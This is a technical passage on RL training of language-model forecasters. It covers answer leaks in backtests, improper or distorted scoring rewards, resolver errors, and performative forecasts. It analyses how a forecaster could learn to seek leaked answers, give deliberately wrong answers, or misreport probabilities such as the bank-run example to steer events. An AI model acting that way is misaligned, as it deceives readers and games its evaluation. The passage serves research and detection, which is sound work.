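The scores suggest that the trained agent did not find many answers. Without market prices, its Brier score on the 265 test questions was 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. If it had found the answers to a tenth of the questions, it would have had to score about 0.282 on the rest to average 0.254.

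No known study directly shows that a forecasting agent learned to seek leaks. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* warns that outcome-only rewards "may reinforce shortcuts", but does not show that this happened. In a cricket-betting task, Zarov and colleagues' agents won 61.8% of their bets, while a well-calibrated market implied 57.5%. They consider this consistent with the agents remembering results from pretraining, a leak the agents would not have had to seek. Researchers could settle the question by training two copies of a model on the same questions, one with a leaky search tool and one with search results saved before the outcomes. They would then have both copies forecast live questions and compare their searches as well as their scores.

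### How to detect leak-seeking

The most reliable check for leaks is to compare how much training improves the score in backtests with how much it improves the score on live questions. Live questions may be easier or harder than the backtest, so the trained model's live score means little unless the untrained model answers the same questions with the same tools. If training improves the score by 0.10 in backtests but not at all on live questions, the backtest gain probably came from leaks.

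This check takes time and many questions. If the difference between the two models' scores typically varies by about 0.2 from question to question, a tester needs roughly 500 live questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of 0.025. Both models must also forecast at about the same time. *Forecast-Dojo* points out that nobody can recreate a live test for a model released later. Saving the search results while the questions are open would solve that problem. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for a trained forecaster.

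A faster method is to plant false leaks. *BAITBENCH* (2026) does this for machine-learning tasks by putting optional shortcuts in the data and rescoring the agent's work on hidden data, which shows whether its gains are real. For forecasting, a tester could add a page to the search results, dated after the cutoff, that reports a made-up outcome. The page would report yes in half of the rollouts on each question and no in the other half. A model that ignores pages dated after the cutoff should give the same forecasts in both cases. If its forecasts average 80% with the first version and 30% with the second, changing the reported outcome moved the average by 50 percentage points. Repeating the test at several stages of training would show whether the model's reliance on leaks is growing.

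To test whether the model seeks leaks as well as believes them, the tester could make the page appear only in searches for the outcome. The test should be long enough for the model to discover that these searches bring up the page. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of Wordle in a row with the solution hidden where they could find it. A model often played several games before using the hidden solution, but after doing so once, it almost always did so again.

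Planting false leaks during training to make real ones useless is less promising. Suppose a share w of the answers the model finds are false. A calibrated model would give each answer it finds a probability of 1 − w and get an expected Brier score of w(1 − w), which reaches 0.25 only when w is one half. In the example above, false answers would have to be as common as true ones before leaks stopped improving the model's score. With that many false answers, the model might also learn to distrust genuine reports.

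Reading rollouts can show how a model uses a leak. Trainers can flag searches for a result or searches that mention a date after the cutoff, then have a judge model check what came back, as Pang and colleagues did. Looking only for suspicious words can miss leaks. When Bao and colleagues gave the leaking variables harmless names, a filter based on names went from catching all ten leaks to catching none, while a check on when each variable became available still caught all ten. The equivalent for forecasting is to record when each page's text first became public.

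Trainers can use rewards to decide where to look for leaks. GRPO already produces several rollouts per question, so trainers can compare the rollouts that opened a certain page with those that did not. If the first group's forecasts are all close to the correct answer and the second group's are not, the page may leak the answer and is worth reading. Trainers can also give the articles the model found to another model that cannot search. When Ye and colleagues did this for AlphaBet, the articles improved the other models' Brier scores by less than 0.02, which suggests that AlphaBet had not learned to find leaked answers.

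Lee and colleagues also treat forecasts close to 0% or 100% as a sign that a model isn't searching and reasoning properly. Such forecasts are most useful as a sign on questions the market considered uncertain at the time, since some events really are almost certain. They may also be the only sign of a leak in a rollout when the leak is in the model's memory.

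## Scores and resolutions that reward the wrong forecast

Outcome rewards can teach a model the wrong probabilities even if nothing about the outcomes leaks. The training algorithm can distort a proper score, and the trainer can reward the wrong thing or keep a model that scored well by luck. The recorded outcomes can also be wrong.

### Dividing by the group's spread

The original version of GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This keeps the updates at a similar size and makes training more stable, but in forecasting it also hides how much worse a confident error is than a cautious one.

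The problem is easiest to see with two rollouts. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that the division then preserves only the sign of the difference between their rewards. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the two rollouts forecast 70% and 99%. The 99% forecast scores slightly better if the event happens and much worse if it doesn't, so the 70% forecast should score better on average. But after the division, the size of the difference no longer matters. The 99% forecast scores better 70% of the time, so the average update favours it.

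Larger groups have the same problem. The table uses the four rollouts from the earlier training-step example, with a Brier reward and a true chance of 0.7.

| Report | Average advantage without the division | Average advantage with the division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.005 | +0.33 |
| 0.7 | +0.035 | +0.31 |
| 0.6 | +0.025 | +0.09 |
| 0.4 | −0.055 | −0.73 |

Without the division, the honest report gets the most reinforcement. With it, the overconfident 0.9 does.

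Ye and colleagues derived a formula for the probability that the model is pushed towards. Let q(k) be the chance of outcome k given the evidence, and let σ(k) be the standard deviation of the rollouts' scores if outcome k occurs. For large groups, the update with the division teaches

q̃(k) = [q(k) / (σ(k) + ε)] / Σⱼ [q(j) / (σ(j) + ε)],

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The taught probabilities match the true ones only if the scores are equally spread out under every outcome.

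Suppose the true chance is 0.2 and the rollouts' forecasts vary slightly around 0.2. Near that point, changing a forecast by a small amount d changes the Brier score by about 1.6d if the event happens and 0.4d if it doesn't. The spread is therefore four times as large when the event happens. Ignoring ε, the taught probability is

(0.2/1.6) / (0.2/1.6 + 0.8/0.4) = 0.125/2.125 ≈ 0.06.

For small variations around any correct forecast q, this simplifies to q²/(q² + (1 − q)²). Once the forecasts have gathered around 0.06, the spreads are even more unequal, and the taught probability falls further, to about 0.015. Repeating the calculation moves the forecast towards 0 for any event with a chance below 50%, and towards 1 for any event with a chance above 50%. Switching to the log score doesn't help, because its spreads near 0.2 also differ by a factor of four.

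Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this behaviour in practice. They first trained a simple model on 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own rate of yes answers. The model could report any whole percentage from 1% to 99%. With the division and a log-score reward, it learned to report 1% for every category with a true rate below one half and 99% for the others. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division.

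They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. In both experiments, accuracy was nearly the same either way, because forecasts of 70% and 99% are both above 50% and so count as the same prediction. Tracking only accuracy would therefore not have revealed the worse calibration.

Ye and colleagues confirmed the effect on real forecasting questions. They trained GLM-4.5-Air with and without the division, and measured the Brier score by adding up the errors over all possible answers. With a Brier reward, the model scored 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it. Part of this difference came from unusable answers, which received the worst possible score. There were 121 with the division and 3 without it. The log-reward runs are a cleaner comparison because both produced few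 unusable answers. Their scores were 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it. Accuracy did not differ significantly in either pair. The division made these models overconfident, but Ye and colleagues note that with more than two possible answers it can also flatten the forecast or shift probability between answers.

When Turtel and colleagues trained their Polymarket forecaster with the division, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without it. A high share of extreme forecasts doesn't prove error, since some events are almost certain, but many of these forecasts were exactly 0 or 1. In one case, the model's output described the chance of an event as "extremely low, almost zero" but gave a forecast of exactly zero.

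The remedy is to leave out the division, but this can make training less stable. When Turtel and colleagues left it out, some of their model's answers mixed English with Chinese or turned into gibberish. They added penalties for foreign-language text, gibberish and missing explanations, which reduced the problem in a longer run on 110,000 questions. In that run, 13.1% of the forecasts were extreme.

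In their later comparison of five scores, Turtel and colleagues also removed the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. Adding this penalty to a proper score can favour a forecast close to the original model's over a better one.

### Choosing what to reward

Open-ended questions give the model a way to earn a good score that yes-or-no questions don't, because it chooses the answer as well as the probability assigned to it.

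Chandak and colleagues compared three rewards for such questions. When the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, training did nothing to keep the model's stated confidence accurate. That confidence became so unreliable that the model would have scored better by stating zero confidence every time.

They also tried a version of the Brier score that gives 1 − (1 − c)² for a correct answer and −c² for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. This improved both accuracy and calibration, but the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of samples. This happened because a guess scores only c² on average when its stated confidence matches its chance of being right. A 5% guess scores 0.0025, hardly more than the 0 for "Unknown", so there is little reward for guessing on hard questions.

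The solution was to add a point for a correct answer. The 5% guess then earns 0.0525 on average. The model still maximizes its expected reward by reporting its true confidence, because the added point doesn't depend on the confidence it reports. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and accuracy improved without worsening the Brier score. OpenForecaster uses this combined reward for open-ended questions and the ordinary Brier score for yes-or-no questions.

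Results are much worse without any reward for being correct. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer factual questions. When the only reward was the Brier score of the model's confidence in its answer, the model got almost no questions right. Its Brier score was still nearly perfect, at about 0.0001, because it had almost no confidence in its wrong answers.

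Adding a reward for correctness fixes this only if the penalty for misplaced confidence is small enough. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that combining correctness with the log score can reward a model for deliberately giving wrong answers. The table shows why for a guess with a 20% chance of being right.

| Reward | Honest guess, stated at 20% | Deliberately wrong answer, stated at 0% |
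|---|---|---|
| 1 point if correct | 0.20 | 0 |
| Brier penalty only | −0.16 | 0 |
| 1 point if correct, with Brier penalty | 0.04 | 0 |
| 2 points if correct, with Brier penalty (OpenForecaster) | 0.24 | 0 |
| 1 point if correct, with log penalty | −0.30 | 0 |

With the log penalty, a deliberately wrong answer scores better than any honest guess that has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Most of the interesting forecasts fall in that range.

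Even on yes-or-no questions, some proper scores are worse rewards than others. Beta(8,8), one of the five scores that Turtel and colleagues compared, depends mostly on whether a forecast is on the right side of 50% and barely distinguishes a forecast of 5% from one of 15%. The model trained on it had a calibration error of 0.095, compared with 0.043 for the model trained on the log score and 0.110 before training. It also had the worst Brier score of the five trained models, at 0.173. In theory, the same forecast is best under all five scores, but in a short training run the model learns mainly from large differences in score.

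Small changes can make a score improper. Trainers often set a minimum for the log score so that a single confident mistake can't produce a very large penalty. Ye and colleagues show that if the minimum corresponds to a probability of 0.1%, a model does best by reporting 0 for any event less likely than that. The gain is tiny, but it could teach a model meant to forecast rare disasters to call them impossible.

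Averaging scores over time can do more damage. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, examined platforms that averaged a forecaster's daily Brier scores over the time a question was open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening at the end of two weeks, and otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves no. The forecaster reports p for two weeks and then, if the event hasn't happened, 0. If the event happens, the two weeks make up the whole average. If it doesn't, they make up only 2/52 of it. The expected score is therefore

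0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²,

which is lowest, and so best, at p = 74%.

A trainer who asks a model about the same event on several dates could make the same mistake by averaging the scores for each event. Ye and colleagues avoid this by scoring each date separately and adding up the results.

### Many questions about one election

Questions about the same period often depend on a few major events. In September 2024, for example, forecasts about US student loans, tariffs and foreign policy in 2025 all depended on who would win the presidential election. A careful forecaster would estimate the probability of an outcome under each possible winner and average the estimates, weighted by each candidate's chance of winning, while a gambler would forecast as if one candidate had already won.

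Paleka and colleagues illustrate the consequences with coin flips. If a hidden fair coin lands heads, each of many later coins has a two-thirds chance of heads. If it lands tails, each has a one-third chance. An honest forecaster, who can't see the hidden coin, reports 50% for every later flip and gets a log score of −0.69 per flip, where higher is better. A gambler who always reports two thirds averages −0.64 if the hidden coin landed heads and −0.87 if it landed tails. Another gambler, who always reports one third, gets the opposite results.

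Before the hidden coin is tossed, each gambler has an expected score of about −0.75, which is lower than an honest forecaster's. But once there are enough flips for ordinary luck to even out, one of the gamblers will almost certainly be in first place. The mistake comes from choosing the winner afterwards rather than from the expected reward.

Trainers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during a training run and keep the one that performs best on a validation set. Ye and colleagues validated on 80 events that closed in January or February 2026, and Chandak and colleagues validated on 207 questions from July 2025. With sets this small and concentrated in time, a checkpoint that happened to overrate one party or expect a ceasefire could score best because of one result. There is no evidence that this happened in either project. Paleka and colleagues doubted in 2025 that language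 models were consistent enough to follow a gambling strategy, but a checkpoint can score best by luck without one.

Some human forecasters gamble on purpose. The winner of a 2022 contest admitted to choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning instead of the accuracy of each answer. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a perfect forecaster competing against 30 others on five questions. It finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when it forecast honestly and 17.3% of the time when it distorted two of its forecasts. The incentive to distort a single forecast was much weaker with about ten questions, but adding questions helps less if they all depend on the same event.

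The same problem can affect the training data. If all the questions come from one election year, the training set contains only one election result, however many questions there are. The updates then reinforce whichever confident forecast happened to be right, and the model learns who won instead of how uncertain the result was.

The main remedy is to test checkpoints on several separate periods and choose the checkpoint with the best average score. Paleka and colleagues stress that each period needs its own forecast cutoff as well as its own questions. With a shared cutoff, the same election could still be undecided in every period. Trainers can also limit the number of questions that depend on any one event. When estimating the uncertainty in a score, they should treat linked questions as a group. Ye and colleagues do this for forecasts made on different dates about the same event, but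 not for different events with a common cause. For contests with prizes, Sempere and Lawsen suggest a lottery in which better scores earn more tickets, so that a forecaster gains by improving its expected score.

Choosing the checkpoint with the best calibration would also be a mistake. Paleka and colleagues give the example of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them 1% is perfectly calibrated but has said nothing useful. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else. The second forecaster is less well calibrated but has a better Brier score, 0.0085 compared with 0.0099.

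### When the recorded answer is wrong

A proper score rewards a model for predicting the recorded answer, which isn't always what happened. According to Paleka and colleagues, Polymarket has repeatedly resolved markets in mistaken or controversial ways. In a 2024 project, Paleka and other researchers also found that an automated resolver based on the search service Perplexity was wrong on 1–5% of questions.

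Questions written from news articles have similar problems. When Chandak and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the source article for each of their training questions, its answer matched the recorded one 95% of the time. The other 5% could be wrong records or mistakes by Qwen. For their test set, but not their training set, they also had a model with web search try each question, and they removed the 15% that it couldn't answer correctly.

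Open-ended questions also need a judge to decide whether the model's answer means the same as the recorded one. Chandak and colleagues used one judge model for training and another for testing, so a model that learned to exploit the first judge's mistakes would not automatically get a better test score. The two judges agreed on about 97% of answers and were right at least 95% of the time in manual checks.

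Turtel and colleagues' argument that a resolver's remaining mistakes only add noise is not quite right, because even random mistakes change the best forecast. If a share η of the answers is flipped at random, an event with a true chance q has a recorded chance of

η + (1 − 2η)q,

and this is the forecast that a proper score rewards.

| True chance | Best forecast with 1% of answers wrong | Best forecast with 5% of answers wrong |
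|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.1% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 5.9% |
| 20% | 20.6% | 23% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

Errors in recorded outcomes have little effect on the forecasts a model learns for events with a moderate chance, but for rare events the effect can be larger than the true probability. If 5% of the recorded outcomes are wrong, a model trained on them would learn to report about 5% for an event that happens once in a thousand cases.

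The choice of score affects how strongly the errors push the model towards these forecasts. In the one-in-a-thousand case with 5% errors, an honest report costs only 0.0025 under the Brier score but about 0.15 under the log score. Paleka and colleagues calculated how a forecaster could protect itself under the log score by never going below a minimum probability t or above 1 − t. If the true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best minimum is

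t = 2η/(1 + 2η),

or about 9% when 5% of the answers are wrong. The average gain is less than 0.005, so this is a poor reason to adopt such a crude rule, but it shows that the honest forecast is no longer the best one.

Mistakes that follow a pattern are harder to deal with. Suppose a resolver records "no" whenever it can't find a report, and so misses 10% of the events that happened. The forecast that scores best for an event with a 50% chance is then 45%. If the resolver misses events in small countries more often, the model can learn to give lower probabilities there. It would be predicting what the resolver will record, even if it can't influence the resolver. This is the right thing for a trader to predict, because the market pays according to its official resolution, but most other users want to know what will happen.

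To measure these errors, a trainer can have people check a random sample of resolutions and calculate separate error rates for yes and no answers and for different topics. If the errors are random and their rate η is known, the trainer can correct a forecast r after training to (r − η)/(1 − 2η). With a 5% error rate, a forecast of 5.9% becomes 1%. This works poorly near the extremes, where a small mistake in the estimated error rate can change the result several-fold. For rare events, a better method is to have a second resolver check every recorded yes using different sources. This takes little work because few answers should be yes, and it covers the records where errors do the most damage.

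## Forecasts that change the event by being read

Training can reward a model for misreporting even if no answers leak and the resolver makes no mistakes. If people act on the forecast, the chance of the event depends on it, so the proof that a proper score rewards honesty no longer applies.

A performative forecast changes the probability of the event it describes. It is self-fulfilling if a higher forecast makes the event more likely, and self-defeating if a higher forecast makes it less likely. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, gives inflation as an example of the first, because people who expect prices to rise may buy early, which pushes prices up. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) describes the opposite case, in which a forecast about the spread of a disease leads to drastic public health measures. The disease then spreads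 less, so the forecast looks wrong in hindsight.

A response function f(p) gives the chance of the event after someone publishes the forecast p. A fixed point is a forecast for which f(p) = p, so it is still correct after people have reacted to it. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) traces the idea to a debate about whether anyone can predict social events at all. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that it was impossible. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and also Herbert Simon, replied by proving that a correct public forecast exists if people's reactions vary continuously with the forecast. For a yes-or-no question, this is because the curve f(p) cannot start below 0 or end above 1, so it must meet the line f(p) = p somewhere. Even when such a forecast exists, a scoring rule may not reward it.

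### A bank run

Suppose a newspaper publishes a model's forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run, in which many depositors withdraw their money at once. Some readers react to the forecast, and the response function is

f(p) = 0.15 + 0.25p.

The chance of a run is 15% if the newspaper publishes 0% and 40% if it publishes 100%. Setting f(p) = p gives a single fixed point, 20%.

With f(p) in place of the fixed chance q, the expected Brier score is

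(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)) = 0.5p² − 0.05p + 0.15.

The best score is at p = 5%, not 20%.

| Published forecast | Chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 0.150 |
| 5% | 16.25% | 0.149 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.160 |
| 30% | 22.5% | 0.180 |

When the newspaper publishes 5% instead of 20%, the model loses 0.013 in accuracy but gains 0.024 because the event becomes more predictable. This misleads readers, since the real chance of a run is more than three times the published figure.

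In this case the misleading forecast also makes a run slightly less likely, but only because a run was unlikely to begin with. If the response function were 0.6 + 0.25p, the fixed point would be 80% and the best-scoring report 95%, which would raise the chance of a run to 84%. Chan derives a general formula for responses of this kind. Without the audit penalty that the paper also considers, a fixed point p* and a slope α below one half give a best report of

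p* + α(2p* − 1)/(2 − 4α),

cut off at 0 and 1. The second term is negative when p* is below 50% and positive when it is above, so self-fulfilling forecasts drift towards the extremes.

The same algebra applies to a self-defeating forecast, for which α is negative. If the chance that an epidemic overwhelms the hospitals is 0.25 − 0.25p, the honest forecast is again 20%. The best-scoring report is now 25%, because the extra alarm lowers the chance to about 19%. In both examples the model scores better by making the outcome more certain.

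### Why no proper score solves the problem

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, asked whether a different proper score would restore honesty. Any proper score for a yes-or-no question has the form

S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p),

where q is the chance of the event, higher scores are better, G is a convex function and g is its slope. If q depends on the report, the expected score changes with p at the rate

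g′(p)(f(p) − p) + g(p)f′(p).

At a fixed point, the first part, which rewards accuracy, is zero, but the second part, which rewards influence, usually is not. A small departure from honesty then loses almost nothing in accuracy and gains something from influence. The paper proves that if a smooth response function is drawn at random, under mild conditions, there is zero probability that an honest forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is also the best-scoring one. The problem can arise even when the audience dampens the forecast's effect, as in the bank example.

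The error is small if the influence is small. Under the Brier score, the gap between the best report and the actual chance is at most

|f′(p)| × |p − ½|.

For the bank this is 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.1125, the gap between 5% and 16.25%. If moving the forecast from 0% to 100% changed the chance of the event by only two percentage points, the gap could not exceed one point. For most questions in forecasting datasets, the forecast probably affects the outcome even less, so this incentive matters mainly for forecasts that many people read and can act on.

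For yes-or-no questions, a trainer who knows an upper limit on the slope of f can choose a proper score that keeps the best report as close as desired to the actual chance. The proof uses an exponential score, with g(p) = e^(Kp). The two parts of the rate of change then balance when p − f(p) = f′(p)/K, so a larger K means a smaller error. With K = 25, the bank forecaster's best report is 21.3%, and the chance of a run is 20.3%.

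The drawback is that the score penalizes some errors far more than others. With K = 25, the penalty for a small misreport is about 500 million times as large when the chance is 90% as when it is 10%. Training on such a score would teach the model almost nothing about unlikely events. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for every score with this guarantee, the ratio between the largest and smallest penalties grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

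Even this solution is unavailable when a question has three or more possible outcomes. For any given strength of influence, some error remains whichever proper score the trainer picks, and for weak influences the error shrinks no faster than the influence. Splitting a question about five candidates into five yes-or-no questions doesn't obviously help, because a forecast about one candidate can change the chances of the others.

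To see how large the errors might be, the researchers generated 1,000 random linear response functions for questions with five outcomes, without using an AI model, and computed the best report under the Brier score. In the 948 cases where the computation finished, the distance between the report and the actual probabilities (the square root of the summed squared errors) averaged 0.10, and in a quarter of them it exceeded 0.138. However, these simulated audiences were very responsive. The paper's regression implies an average influence of about 0.56, more than twice the slope in the bank example. The location of the fixed point mattered at least as much as the strength of the influence, and errors tended to be larger when the fixed point was far from an even spread over the five outcomes.

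### Several honest answers

A response function can have more than one fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example of a bank whose depositors stay calm if a run seems unlikely and panic if it seems likely:

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all honest, and those of 10% and 90% have the same expected Brier score, 0.09. The best-scoring forecast is 100%, which raises the chance of a run to about 95% and has an expected score of 0.054. The best low forecast, about 3%, has a worse expected score, 0.078. A forecaster that maximised its reward would therefore forecast a run at 100%, even though an honest forecast of 10% would probably have prevented it.

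Requiring honesty would not fully solve this, because someone or something still has to pick one of the honest answers. Heitzig considers this choice the main danger, since a capable system could use it to favour outcomes that suit it, such as a more predictable world. The exponential score gives higher forecasts a larger reward, so among several fixed points it favours the highest, which here means the run. A trainer could reverse the formula to favour the lowest, but would then have to know in advance which outcome was better for each question.

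### Stable forecasts

*Performative Prediction* (2020) distinguishes two standards for a model that affects what it predicts. A model is performatively optimal if it has the best expected score once its own influence is counted. It is performatively stable if no other model would have a better expected score on the outcomes it has produced, with those outcomes held fixed. In the bank example, a forecast of 5% is optimal but not stable. If the newspaper published 5% for many similar banks, about 16% of them would suffer a run, and a forecast of 16% would have scored better on those outcomes. A forecast of 20% is stable because about 20% of the banks would then suffer a run. With a strictly proper score, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points.

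Simple retraining can reach a stable forecast. If the newspaper starts at 5% and always publishes the frequency of runs that followed the previous forecast, its forecasts rise to 16.3%, 19.1% and 19.8%, and approach 20%. With the second bank, any starting forecast below 60% leads to 10%, and any above 60% leads to 90%. The starting forecast then determines whether a run is likely, even though nobody chose it for that reason.

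A stable forecast can have a poor score. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that when the audience responds strongly enough, methods that search for stable points can end up at the worst-scoring model. For example, if publishing a forecast of p makes the event's probability f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, the only honest forecast is 50%, because no other forecast gives readers the right probability. Its expected Brier score is 0.25, which is worse than the 0.10 for forecasts of 0% or 100%, so a trainer who judges forecasters by their scores would reject it.

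### When training can teach influence

All of this describes what a score-maximising forecaster would report. Training can teach such behaviour only if the outcome is still open when the model answers, the forecast reaches people whose reactions can change the outcome, and the update gives more credit to forecasts that had a favourable influence.

Backtests don't meet the first condition because the outcome is already a fixed number. A rollout can get a higher reward only by moving its probability closer to that number.

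But past forecasts may have affected the outcomes in a backtest. Suppose a company publishes its model's forecasts throughout 2026 and trains a successor on the same questions in 2027. The successor can't change what happened, but it learns how often events occurred after people had read the earlier forecasts. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this as a two-step loop: developers optimise a model, then its deployment shifts the outcomes. Like the newspaper's revisions, such a loop tends towards a fixed point if the audience's response is weak enough.

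Live training can meet the first condition, but current projects do not meet the others. Han and colleagues store their models' forecasts until the next evening, so readers cannot react to them. This may change, since Turtel and colleagues say in *Future-as-Label* that they are exploring feedback loops during deployment.

### What subtracting the group average does

If a trainer publishes forecasts and rewards them based on live outcomes, whether GRPO teaches the model to influence those outcomes depends on a detail of the reward calculation. The argument below is a new, unpublished calculation that nobody has tested in a training run.

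The model produces G rollouts on one question. The trainer publishes one of them, chosen at random, and later scores all of them against the same outcome y. Let m be the model's average forecast, and write each rollout's forecast as m + dᵢ, where the deviations dᵢ are small and average zero. With the negative Brier score, the reward is

rᵢ = −(m − y)² − 2(m − y)dᵢ − dᵢ².

If rollout k is the published one, the chance that y = 1 is approximately f(m) + f′(m)dₖ. Its influence on the rewards comes mainly through the first term, whose expected value changes with dₖ at the rate −(1 − 2m)f′(m). This is the reward for making the event more predictable. But the first term is the same for every rollout in the group, so subtracting the group's average reward removes it completely. The advantage is

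Aᵢ = 2(y − m)(dᵢ − d̄) − (dᵢ² − v),

where d̄ is the average deviation in the group and v is the average squared deviation. Averaged over outcomes, the largest part is

2(f(m) − m)(dᵢ − d̄).

Training favours higher forecasts when f(m), the event's probability given an average forecast of m, is above m, and lower forecasts when it is below. The updates therefore lead the average forecast to a fixed point, where f(m) = m.

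A baseline that ignores the outcome, such as the average reward on earlier questions, leaves the first term in place. With one published rollout per question, training would settle at 5% in the first bank example. With four rollouts, only one of them published, the other three dilute the reward for influence, and training would settle at about 17%. If the trainer subtracts the group average instead, training would settle at 20%.

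This result qualifies a warning from Oesterheld and colleagues. They point out that differentiating the score on each realised outcome leads to fixed points, while policy gradient methods, which include GRPO, lead to performatively optimal reports. But when all the rollouts share one outcome, the group average makes GRPO behave approximately like the first method.

This protection depends on all the forecasts in a group sharing one outcome. Suppose a tutoring company tells each of four similar students a different chance of finishing a course, then compares the four forecasts as one group. Each student's outcome depends on the forecast that student received, so the rewards for influence differ within the group and subtracting the average no longer removes them.

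Even with a shared outcome, a small reward for influence remains. The published rollout gains on the others if it moves the outcome towards its own forecast and away from theirs. This doesn't favour high or low forecasts, provided that the deviations are symmetric, but it does favour persuasive ones. If forecasts typically differ from the average by 10 percentage points and the response has a slope of 0.25, the published rollout's expected advantage from this effect is only about

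2 × 0.25 × 0.1² = 0.005.

In a large group, few of the rollouts that drive the update can benefit. But the effect grows with the square of the deviations, so it could matter for a model whose forecasts vary widely and come with convincing explanations.

The calculation also fails if the rollouts cluster around different fixed points. Suppose a bank's stable fixed points are 10% and 70%, and three rollouts in four say 70%. Publishing one at random makes the average chance of a run 55%. That is closer to 70% than to 10%, so the update reinforces the 70% forecasts, even though a forecaster that always said 10% would have a much better Brier score (0.09 against 0.21). In general, the update reinforces the larger cluster. Subtracting the average therefore removes the reward for choosing the more predictable fixed point, but makes the model tend to keep whichever one it already favoured. With or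 without the subtraction, the reward does not depend on whether a bank run is bad.

### Selecting the best-scoring forecaster

Decisions outside the training updates can also favor models that influence events. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) warns that choosing checkpoints by their errors on outcomes after deployment would create pressure to steer the world. If each checkpoint publishes its own forecasts for a month and the trainer keeps the one with the best score, a checkpoint can be chosen because publishing its forecasts made the events easier to predict.

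*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this kind of selection in very small experiments. In one, a program had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, so without manipulation the best prediction for each was zero. However, predicting more than 0.5 for the second number made the first one perfectly predictable in the next round. A program trained by ordinary gradient descent did not learn to exploit this. Under population-based training, which runs many copies in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, programs in large populations often learned to predict the second number less accurately to make the first one easier to predict.

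In a second experiment, a program played a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point immediately and raised it by a full point in the next round. The researchers set the program to value only the current reward, so it should never have cooperated. It almost never did under ordinary training, but it often did under population-based training. Cooperation could also arise without selection among a population. In three of five runs with Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, the program ended up cooperating 80–90% of the time. It tended to repeat its moves, so the estimated value of the current move included the benefit of the previous one.

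In a simulated news service, population-based training made a recommender more accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy. All these environments were built to make influence possible and the programs were tiny, so the results can't show how often influence would occur with a language model. But they show that a method that looks safe one update at a time can become unsafe when someone adds a selection step. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) names economic competition as another possible source of this selection. Customers who always buy from the forecasting company with the best record could unintentionally reward influence.

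### Incentives and motives

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if a behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the learner would adopt the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner does adopt it. The reward in a backtest provides no incentive to influence outcomes, but the trained model could still have a motive to influence events, meaning that it picks its forecasts partly for their effect on those events or on its future scores.

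Backtests could produce such a motive because they can reward two different kinds of model equally. One model reports what it believes. The other aims for the best possible score, and reports what it believes only because that maximises its score in a backtest. Their forecasts are identical throughout training, so the reward cannot distinguish them. After release, the second model might take into account that depositors will read its forecast, and report 5% for the bank instead of 20%. *Joint Scoring Rules* raises this possibility for models trained only on historical data. A model that aimed for accuracy over many years could go further, since good strategies for that goal might include making the world more predictable, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) observes.

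However, the second model has to take its score into account as well as the question, which brings no extra reward in a backtest. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, argue that because prediction is such a simple objective, a model trained on it is more likely than most to adopt the intended goal, which is to make each forecast as accurate as possible without using early forecasts to make later ones easier. Oesterheld and colleagues likewise suggest that a model trained on historical data may just try to match its forecasts to its picture of the world. If that picture includes people's reactions to the forecasts, the only forecasts that match are fixed points.

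This reply is weaker for forecasters trained with GRPO than for the models it was written about. Hubinger and colleagues mainly discuss models pretrained to predict text, and they are unsure how well their account fits models later trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Forecasting projects often start from models already trained with reinforcement learning on other tasks, some of which reward planning ahead. Even a model whose only goal was honesty might not be harmless. The forum post *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* warns that a forecaster trained towards fixed points may still influence outcomes to find one.

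No experiment seems to have settled this question for language models, but a basic test would be easy to run. Researchers could describe made-up banks to a forecaster before and after backtest training, and tell it the response function and the scoring rule. For the first bank, an honest model should answer 20% and a score-maximising one 5%. If answers moved towards 5% after training, and towards the score-maximising answers for other response functions, the training would have made the model more willing to trade honesty for score. An answer of 20% would be weaker evidence, because a model might fail to do the calculation, or behave differently when it believes its readers are real.

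## Agents that can act on the event they forecast

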